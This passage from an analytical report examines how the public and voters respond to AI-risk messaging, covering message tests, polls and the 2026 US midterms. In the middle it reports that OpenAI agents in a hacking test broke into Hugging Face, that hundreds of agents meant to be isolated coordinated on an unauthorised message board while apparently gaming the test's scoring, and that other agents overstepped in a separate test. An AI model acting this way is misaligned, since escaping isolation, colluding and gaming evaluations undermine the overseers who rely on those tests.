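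Experiments also make people pay attention to text that many would scroll past outside a survey. Battiston and colleagues required people to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, and Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test. Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit (2010) compared survey experiments with the effects of real news on the same subjects. The news mostly changed the opinions of people who were likely to have seen it, and its effects on the public as a whole were smaller than those in the experiments.

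Each experiment on AI exposed people to a message only once, whereas a campaign or a run of news stories can repeat it for months. Repetition could produce an effect that a single text does not. Opponents can repeat their replies too, and the order in which people hear the two sides may then matter. When Chong and Druckman (2010) presented competing arguments several weeks apart, most people gave more weight to whichever they had heard last.

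## Message rankings and focus groups

Survey experiments are an expensive way to choose among many messages. To compare 18 messages with a control group and reliably detect effects of five percentage points, researchers would need almost 30,000 people. A message test needs far fewer because each person judges many messages, but it measures which messages people prefer, and those may not be the ones that change their minds.

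### How maximum difference scaling works

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Its partners were Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

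Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It stops people from giving every message a high mark. The simplest way to score a message is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Suppose ten people each see the same four messages.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1)/10 = +0.4 |
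| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1)/10 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3)/10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5)/10 = −0.4 |

Every question produces one winner and one loser, so these scores add up to zero. In the Seismic test each message appeared about 3,540 times, which is enough for researchers to also fit a statistical model that accounts for which other messages each one was compared with.

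### Jobs first, extinction last

Jobs ranked first, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, ahead of inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to concrete, everyday harms and not to abstract ones. But familiarity cannot fully explain the ranking, because few Americans have any experience of weapons of mass destruction, while many have experienced poor mental health.

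Each theme's average also depends on only three sentences. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the theme's average. The other two averaged about zero. A badly worded extinction message could have lowered its theme's average in the same way.

The paper's abstract says existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth out of six, and in some other groups it was second to last. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs, while those aged 25 to 34 preferred the message about inequality.

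Jobs scored high as a message, but participants in the researchers' own focus groups rarely connected a threat to their job with politics, even though they cared deeply about work. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore rank highly and still lead few people to write to Congress.

### Why a low rank does not mean failure

A negative score means that more people picked the message as the weakest than as the strongest, not that it put anyone off. Suppose that, out of every 100 readers, the jobs message in the table above leads 8 to contact their representative, the children message 7, the weapons message 6 and the extinction message 5. The extinction message could still score −0.4, even though it works more than half as well as the jobs message. If all four messages were useless, one would still come first.

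An average can also hide a message's enthusiasts. If 30 people in 100 find a message the most compelling and 30 find it the least compelling, it scores zero, the same as a message that nobody picks as either. A campaign that needs a few thousand volunteers might prefer the divisive message.

Researchers can only tell whether a message has an effect by comparing people who saw it with people who saw no message. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed such an effect for extinction headlines. Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their test supports a narrower claim, that most Americans in October 2025 would have found a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction if shown both side by side.

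### Dial tests before and after Hugging Face

In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages gain or lose their support. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first took place on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

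The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible.

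Other parts of the script changed too. The new version admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the higher-scoring claim that AI is dehumanising. Participants were not randomly assigned to the scripts, and the rounds were two weeks apart, so news in between may have affected responses. Engagious does not report group sizes or scores. If each round had included 20 conservatives, a rise from 8 persuaded to 12 could easily have been due to chance. A proper comparison would randomly assign each version to half of a much larger sample of conservatives.

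Engagious does not name a sponsor. The firm tests messages for businesses and advocacy groups, and holds monthly focus groups for its *Swing Voter Project* with people who voted for Joe Biden and then Donald Trump. Its summary recommends a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so the sponsor probably wanted guardrails. Participants also heard a script that praised AI's benefits and found its arguments weak, but the industry's own writers might have written a better one.

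Possibly the most useful result, from the first round, was that participants supported all six policies in the script, including compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them. Some conservative men feared that nothing would hold China back, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

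### A larger British test

The research group Diffusion ran a much bigger dial test in Britain. For its *UK Compass*, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in November and December 2025. Respondents heard five recorded messages in random order and moved a slider that started at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Afterwards they rated each message again.

While people listened, the message about keeping AI under human control and preventing "runaway risks" finished at 66.1 on the slider, the lowest of the five but well above the neutral point. A message proposing an independent regulator with the power to switch off unsafe systems reached 72.2. After people had time to reflect, a message about innovation and growth came last, at 67.1, and most groups rated the runaway-risk message higher than they had while listening.

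A message that AI companies should pay for the creative work they use received the highest rating on reflection, 75.4. Support rose by almost 12 points in eight seconds when the speaker called the current practice "robbery". Diffusion concludes that messages work best when they name a responsible party, a concrete harm and a remedy. That is plausible, but the five messages differed in too many ways for the test to show why this one rated highest.

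The survey's size, random order and published methods make it better evidence than a handful of focus groups. But it measured how persuasive people found the messages, and without a control group it could not show whether anyone's opinion changed. Diffusion did the work in partnership with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, and its recommendations favour tougher regulation.

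Diffusion also held five focus groups in April 2026. One participant called talk of losing control "scaremongering" and compared it to the fuss over Y2K. Another said people could just pull the plug. Both spoke three months before the Hugging Face attack, so their answers don't show whether hearing about it would have changed their minds.

### Who delivers the warning

Company leaders know their technology, and a leader who warns about it can be persuasive because he appears to be speaking against his own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) found that a convicted criminal could persuade people when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. A leader loses this advantage if listeners think the warning helps sell the product.

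Many people suspect that warnings about AI risk are a form of marketing. Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) argued that talk of doom supports the industry's claim to be building something powerful and therefore valuable. In Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), OpenAI's Altman accuses his competitor Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for limiting access to a powerful new model while Amodei warned of an employment crisis. Fast Company Middle East notes that OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to that too.

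Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports that some executives say the companies' warnings are honest. The warnings may also hurt the companies if frightened voters demand regulation. A limited release gives up some sales, which is a sign of sincerity, but it also attracts publicity. A warning can be both sincere and good for business, and neither shows whether it is true. Outside testers' results are better evidence of that than guesses about a chief executive's motives.

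Polls on trust in companies offer only indirect evidence. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of US voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Some of those voters may have believed the executives' warnings and distrusted them because they kept building the technology anyway. The Future of Life Institute found that people who knew less about AI were more likely to rely on companies for guidance on how to develop it. Company warnings may therefore have the most influence on people who are least able to check them.

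Independent scientists seem to have an advantage, since Navigator's respondents said they would most trust independent experts to regulate AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that Americans wanted policy debates to focus slightly more on science than on the public's values (57% to 42%). But trust in experts to write rules may not extend to their forecasts, since the argument from expert opinion was the least persuasive in AI Impacts' informal test.

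Departing employees have seen the company's work and no longer depend on it for a salary. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and began to warn about the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Such a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still make bad forecasts, and some former employees have grievances or new jobs with competitors.

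Officials may struggle to be heard, at least in Britain. Diffusion found that 80% of adults distrusted the government's ability to control AI. In its measure of net favourability (the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one), independent regulators scored +26, the AI Security Institute −8 and AI companies −24. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that worldwide searches for "AI extinction" barely changed when the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

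None of these findings comes from an experiment that gave people the same AI warning from different speakers. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 60% of US voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment. Only 32% agreed with a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that AI might be the best thing civilisation has created. Voters weren't told who had made the statements, so the survey doesn't show whether a pope is a better messenger than an investor.

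The choice of messenger may also matter less over time. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students articles from sources they trusted or distrusted. Immediately afterwards, the trusted sources had changed far more opinions, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared.

### Starting from familiar harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to mobilise people over jobs and children first, then use that support to pass laws that also cover catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmentalism, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one political cause. In their example, anger over suicides linked to chatbots leads to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, company liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same powers against rarer and worse dangers.

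Search data offer slight support for such a spillover. In August 2025, searches for "AI extinction" rose at the same time as a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide". But any burst of news about AI might have increased searches for "AI extinction".

Engagious tried the same move within a single script, which went from jobs and data centres to catastrophe and then to new rules. In the first round, starting with familiar problems did not make catastrophe plausible to conservatives. The script also needed a real incident, which Engagious had not expected. Engagious did not test a script that began with catastrophe, so it is unclear whether the familiar problems helped. The Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied began with extinction, and it did worry newcomers, but they had chosen to attend.

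### Whether the strategy misleads people

Suppose a mother signs a petition to make chatbots safer for children, and the organisers present her name to Congress as support for halting frontier AI, which she never endorsed. If she finds out, she may ignore their next warning, and their opponents can call the concern for children a pretext.

Campaigners can reply that they care about both problems and that most political coalitions contain people with different motives. This answers the objection only if they are open about their aims. Irreplaceable states both kinds of concern on its website, and the Engagious script described catastrophic risks before it proposed any rules. Someone who hears all the reasons, in whatever order, can decide which to accept. A campaign may lose some support by being open, but none of these tests measured how much.

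Vivid stories can make a harm seem more common than it is. Trippenbach and colleagues consider such stories useful "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that follows this advice gains attention by encouraging people to overestimate how common the harm is. It could tell a story about a suicide linked to a chatbot honestly by stating how many cases investigators have confirmed and that the true rate is unknown.

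### Whether it wins the right rules

People angry about a familiar harm usually ask for a rule against it. Toscano and Stone found that about 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 76% of voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Such rules vary greatly in how much they could do about loss of control.

| Familiar harm | Possible rule | Likely use against loss of control |
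|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Employers report layoffs caused by AI | None |
| Unpaid use of creative work | Companies obtain consent and pay | Very little |
| Harm to children | Age limits on chatbots | None |
| Harm to children | Safety tests before release | Some, if testers also look for dangerous capabilities |
| Harm to any user | Companies are liable for damage | Some, but weak if the damage exceeds what a company can pay |
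| Concealed harms | Protection for whistleblowers | Considerable, if staff know about the danger |

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could stall at age limits or content warnings, which might calm the public without giving regulators any useful power. The campaign could also provoke the industry into dismissing all AI risk as a moral panic. They propose presenting each harm as evidence that AI needs general regulation, and continuing to push after the first victory. The public lost interest after the nuclear test ban, which is a discouraging precedent. However, people who think loss of control is unlikely would consider a law that only protects children a success.

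Campaigners could instead choose the rule first and then look for honest reasons to support it. Diffusion's message proposed an independent regulator with powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe AI systems, and it appealed to people with very different views of AI. Engagious' participants likewise backed safety measures without first accepting that AI might cause a catastrophe. But approving a rule in a test takes almost no effort, and people who approve of AI audits may never mention them to a legislator, whereas parents who have seen a chatbot harm their child will probably contact one.

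## How the public responded to the events of 2026

Researchers who test messages choose which harms to describe, but in 2026 people also heard about real ones. AI agents broke into a company's systems in July, and researchers and executives issued warnings throughout the autumn. On 3 November Americans elected a new Congress, and some voted on local data centre proposals. These events reached far more people than any dial test, but there was no control group of people who hadn't heard of them.

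### What theories of attention predict

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (1997) studied how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and a nuclear accident. He focused on whether such events draw public and political attention to a problem, and called those that do "focusing events". He defines a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests that worse could follow, it affects a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. This definition avoids the circularity of calling an event focusing only because attention rose afterwards.

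Groups that already wanted change can use such an event to argue that existing policy has failed. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. It passed a law in August 1990. Birkland found that such groups affected how Congress responded to disasters. Scientists and engineers had long pressed for better protection against earthquakes, but few groups did the same for hurricanes, so after a hurricane Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

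The economist Anthony Downs (1972) described how public attention to a problem fades. In his issue-attention cycle, experts know about a problem before the public does. Then something alarms people and they demand a solution. As they realise what a solution would require, many lose interest, and the problem then gets only occasional attention. Downs thought this most likely when few people suffer from the problem, when many or powerful people benefit from whatever causes it, and when the subject stops being exciting. AI seems to meet at least the first two conditions, since few people have suffered from an escaped AI agent and many use AI tools.

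If Birkland's account applies to AI, attention should jump soon after an incident. If Downs is right, attention should later fall even if the danger remains. Polls taken by November 2026 can test only the first prediction, because a decline could take years.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times reports that neither company knew at first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, according to the technical report it published in August.

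METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI and the research group Redwood published theirs. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

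People can reasonably draw different lessons from this. The agents were in a hacking test and were apparently pursuing a score, so the attack is not evidence that they were hostile to people. But the test's isolation had failed, and hundreds of agents had cooperated in something their developer did not intend. A similar argument followed the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Critics said the accident had nearly become a disaster, while the industry said the containment building had worked.

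The attack was sudden and rare, and a sign that worse could follow. But the direct victim was a company that many voters had probably never heard of, and the facts came out over six weeks. Most of the people in Engagious' August dial tests didn't know about the attack, so they couldn't have reacted to it. Legislators and campaigners soon learned of it, and bills followed.

### Other warnings that summer and autumn

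The attack was only one of several events that could have changed opinions in those months:

- **July:** Employees of AI companies signed their letter about pacing AI development, agents overstepped in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, and Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its models.
- **August:** Stanford economists reported the 19% gap in young workers' employment.
- **September:** An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked there, put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its pace.
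- **October:** Academics proposed a ten-year pause in training frontier models, and Irreplaceable held its walkout.

The September warnings probably reached more people than the attack. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, as reported by the Straits Times, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People often exaggerate how closely they follow the news, so the true share may be lower.

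### The same questions before and after

Comparing answers to one question over time avoids the differences in wording that make polls hard to compare. The Reuters/Ipsos and Navigator polls repeated these questions:

| Pollster | What the question measured | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
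| Reuters/Ipsos | Fear that AI threatens humankind | August 2025 | About the same (October 2026) |
| Navigator | AI needs more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| Navigator | AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October 2026) |

Two polls can give different figures even if nobody has changed their mind, because each uses a different sample. If the shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the samples contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the 95% margin for the difference is about

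1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults in September. If the August sample was the same size, the margin of error on the change between the two polls is about 3.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 3-point rise. The true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven.

The September figure was also the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March, but that is weak evidence of a trend. If they had asked every month and opinion had never changed, September's figure would still have had a one-in-seven chance of being the highest.

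A more basic problem is that both polls came after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. They can show how opinion changed around the time of the August reports and the September warnings, but not how people first reacted to the attack. The question about a threat to humankind was also asked before the disclosure, and the share barely changed. A large, lasting increase in fear over the whole period is therefore unlikely, though fear could have fallen during the year and recovered after July.

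The six-point rise in support for more regulation in Navigator's polls is probably not due to chance. If each poll included 1,000 people, the margin of error for the difference would be about four points. But much of the rise could have come before the attack, because the first poll took place seven months before it.

The priority people gave AI rose much more, and the rise looks more closely linked to the autumn. Navigator Research reports that the share of respondents putting AI in their top five issues was 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. It had risen by four points between December and August, or half a point a month. At that pace it would have reached 12% in October.

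Events after August may explain those extra nine points, but the figures can't show which ones. The late-August reports, the resignation, the industry's calls for a slowdown and the election campaign all fell within a few weeks. Arguments about data centres also intensified as the election approached. Extrapolating from two polls is also a poor guide to what would otherwise have happened, since nobody knows whether the earlier rise was steady.

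Navigator also asked people to choose their top two concerns about AI. Safety and security came first, with 44%, followed by the economy and society, with 35% each. Navigator also asked about higher energy costs, but they were not among the top three. This is some reason to think that people gave AI higher priority because of more than electricity bills. But the safety category included scams and cyberattacks as well as threats to humanity, so the 44% doesn't measure fear of losing control of AI.

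In these polls, the salience of AI rose much more than concern about it. That fits Birkland's account, since people who already worried about AI may have given it higher priority when it was constantly in the news. AI still ranked far behind inflation, and a few months of polls cannot show whether the rise will last.

Jordi Muñoz, Albert Falcó-Gimeno and Enrique Hernández (2020) describe a better way to study such events. If unexpected news breaks during a survey, researchers can compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after, which leaves little time for long-term trends to affect the comparison. Researchers still have to check that the two groups are similar, because people who answer a survey early may differ from those who answer later. A survey already running on 16 July could have given a much clearer estimate of the public's first reaction to the Hugging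 Face news.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Adam Raine's suicide and his family's lawsuit against OpenAI had drawn public attention to AI in 2025. Unlike the Hugging Face attack, his story involved an identifiable victim, a grieving family and a product that many readers had on their phones.

Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked three times: in April 2023, after news of an unnamed Belgian man's death; in October 2024, after news of the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida; and in August 2025, after news of Adam Raine's death. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement on AI risk. Only the Raine coverage coincided with a rise in searches for "AI regulation".

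The contrast suggests that a story about one death can prompt more interest in regulation than a warning that everyone could die. However, an identifiable victim cannot be the whole explanation, because Sewell Setzer was also a named child whose mother sued a chatbot company, and his story did not lead to a similar rise in searches for regulation. Far more people used ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case, than the service Setzer had used, which might have made the Raine story feel more relevant to their own lives. Each case may also have added to the effect of the earlier ones.

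Search data also have limits. The figures come from Google Trends, which reports search interest relative to the highest point in the comparison, not the number of searches, so a huge surge in one term can make a real change in another look flat. Some people who searched for "AI regulation" may have been students, journalists or opponents of new rules.

The surge also did not make AI a national priority for most people. In Navigator's December 2025 poll, about three months after the Raine coverage, only 7% put AI in their top five issues. There is no comparable figure from before August, when the share could have been even lower. But participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups repeatedly named both boys as examples of the worst AI could do.

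The Hugging Face attack differed from these deaths in too many ways for a comparison to show how much a human victim affects the public's response. Nobody died in the attack, the victim was a company, and understanding it took some technical knowledge. An experiment could measure this effect better by giving people reports of the same AI failure with and without a named person who was harmed.

### One election, many measures of importance

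Measures of how much voters cared about AI in the midterm elections varied widely. In exit polls, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote. The 56% reported from the NBC exit poll also included those who called them a major factor. But in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described AI as "literally the bottom option at one percent".

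Other surveys fell between these extremes. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports registered voters' separate ratings of 16 issues. Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* describes an AP-NORC poll on the next Congress's work. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites a New York Times/Siena poll from October.

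| Source | What people had to say about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute (New York Times/Siena) | It is the most important issue in their vote | Under 1% |
| Mills (Cygnal) | It drove their vote | 1% |
| Navigator Research | It is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 21% |
| Exit polls | It was crucial to their vote | 23% |
| Boston 25 News (AP-NORC) | New AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | About 40% |
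| Pew Research Center | It is very important to their vote | 44% |
| NBC exit poll | It was a crucial or major factor | 56% |

These figures could all be accurate. Suppose 100 voters rate each issue out of 10. Everyone gives the cost of living 9, while 44 people give AI 8 and the other 56 give it 3. If a score of 8 or more counts as very important, 44% find AI very important. But if each voter names only the issue they rated highest, nobody names AI.

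The surveys also covered different groups, from adults in general to people who had just voted, and some questions combined AI with data centres.

AI's rank among issues varied much less than the percentages. It came 11th of 16 in Pew Research Center's survey and, according to the Cato Institute, 10th of 11 in a Gallup poll, ahead of only climate change. It came last in several NBC exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. Journalists could therefore use the NBC figures to report either that AI mattered to most voters or that it mattered least of the issues polled.

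People may also be wrong about what influenced them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Likewise, a voter who disliked a candidate's closeness to technology companies might tell a pollster that the economy decided their vote.

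A small share of voters can still matter in a close race. If AI was the deciding issue for 1% of voters, and half of them switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of it, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If the other half would have voted the same way anyway, their interest in AI didn't affect the result.

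### Local votes on data centres

Voters gave a much clearer answer when they voted directly on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counted 41 local contests on 3 November, of which opponents of data centres won 40.

| What voters did | Contests | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
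| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
| Approved other limits, such as zoning or a public vote | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected steps towards particular projects | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

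Opponents lost only one contest, in the town of Harwood (last row). The measure would have required a review of certain developments, including data centres, so its defeat did not approve a data centre.

Of these 40 results, 21 were wins for opponents in Ohio and nine were non-binding, so they are not 40 independent measurements of American opinion. The Cato Institute makes a similar point about Ohio but says 21 restrictions passed there. Bonatesta's breakdown shows that 15 did. In the other six contests, voters rejected proposals that favoured data centres.

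The places that voted were not a random sample, because a town is more likely to hold a vote if it already faces a data centre project or has organised opponents. But a tendency to vote yes can't explain the results, because opponents won both when they needed a yes and when they needed a no. National surveys also found more opposition than support. In Pew Research Center's survey, 61% of registered voters disliked leaders who supported data centres nearby, and 8% liked such leaders.

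This opposition began long before the Hugging Face attack. In November 2025, Democrats beat two Republican members of Georgia's utility regulator after a campaign about electricity prices (Broadband Breakfast, *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers*, 2025). In April 2026, voters in a Wisconsin city approved limits on data centres by about two to one (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, 2026). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14% (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026). Opponents of data centres won all six local votes held before 3 November.

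People's reasons were mostly local too. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 Americans by academic researchers. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% said they generally distrusted AI or the industry. One respondent wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which is close to what safety campaigners ask for.

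Buildings can also come to symbolise worries about the technology inside them. In Buchanan's focus groups, which Mills describes, people called data centres "soulless" and complained that hardly anyone worked in them. Some thought the centres might increase surveillance. Being told that the centres supported services such as Netflix and satellite navigation did not win people over, because those services already worked.

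CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre in their community. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily suspects that distrust of AI led some of them to oppose data centres. But people who are angry about noise from a data centre may also come to distrust AI, and an exit poll can't show which attitude came first.

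### Whether data centres decided votes for Congress

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Several winning candidates had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race and Gina Hinojosa in the Texas governor's race. Researchers writing in Talking Points Memo suggest the two results are related. In their August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat in the House and 25% for a Republican. The association remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

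The survey shows that opponents of data centres leaned towards the Democrats, but not that data centres caused this. Someone angry with President Trump might have disliked data centres partly because he promoted them, and adjusting for party and ideology only partly removes that problem. The survey also recorded voting intentions more than two months before the election.

Many voters also separated their view of data centres from their choice of party. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Persily said in a webinar, reported by Mills, that both Democratic and Republican areas had restricted data centres. If most voters in both parties share a view, they have little reason to switch parties over it unless the candidates clearly differ.

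The economy is the simpler explanation for the national result. CBS News (2026) describes an electorate unhappy with prices, tariffs and the war with Iran, and calls the election a referendum on Trump. Democrats also gained state legislative seats across 33 states, which suggests a national swing more than a series of local disputes. But the explanations overlap, since a voter who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill would have been voting on both data centres and the cost of living.

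Researchers could test whether data centre proposals affected votes for Congress by comparing places where a developer proposed one with similar places where none did. If the places with proposals swung further towards candidates who opposed data centres, the proposals probably played a part. Researchers would have to account for developers choosing sites with cheap land and power, since those places may differ politically from others.

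There is even less evidence that concern about risks from AI models decided votes. The new members of Congress include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign, but he ran in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere. Exit polls that combined AI with data centres can't distinguish voters who feared losing control of AI from those who feared a higher water bill.

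### What the super PACs achieved

A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They spent most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher totals for the two main networks, which may include spending that the $79 million leaves out.

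| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending in NDTV Profit's report | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The two networks agree on more than their fight suggests. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, both support some safeguards and protection for children online, and they differ most over whether a national standard should replace state laws. Anthropic gave its first $20 million to Public First Action in February to oppose a freeze on state laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to WYSU (2026).

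Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. Many of the candidates it backed were running in safe seats and would probably have won without its support.

The two networks opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. NDTV Profit calls the defeat perhaps Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who thought the group did not celebrate because it knew it had not caused the defeat.

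In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. The nickname may have hurt Graham, but Republicans also lost in places where AI money played no obvious part. Stan adds that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either Leading the Future or Public First lost. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of AI regulation, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better.

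White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. However, one cryptocurrency super PAC accounted for $166 million of the $250 million, so the total reflects that industry's failure more than voters' views on AI.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) interprets the election as a repudiation of the AI industry's biggest donors. Brad Carson of Public First called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The Cato Institute argues that AI was on many voters' minds but did not define the election. It also argues that local communities should decide about data centres, without a national ban.

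Buchanan's poll suggests that both sides may be partly right. Almost nobody said AI had driven their vote, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the webinar described by Mills that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about one specific thing AI had done. He also warned against treating local votes as a national mandate, because some areas want the investment. Those votes are an even weaker guide to opinion on testing frontier models, which none of the 41 ballots mentioned.

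## What moves legislators

Members of Congress had no ballot result to guide them, so they had to judge in other ways whether voters cared about testing frontier models. Legislators may act on an AI risk because they think voters want them to, because constituents contact them, because experts show them evidence, or because something goes wrong. Political scientists have studied all four influences on real politicians, but only one of the experiments described here concerned AI.

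### What they think voters want

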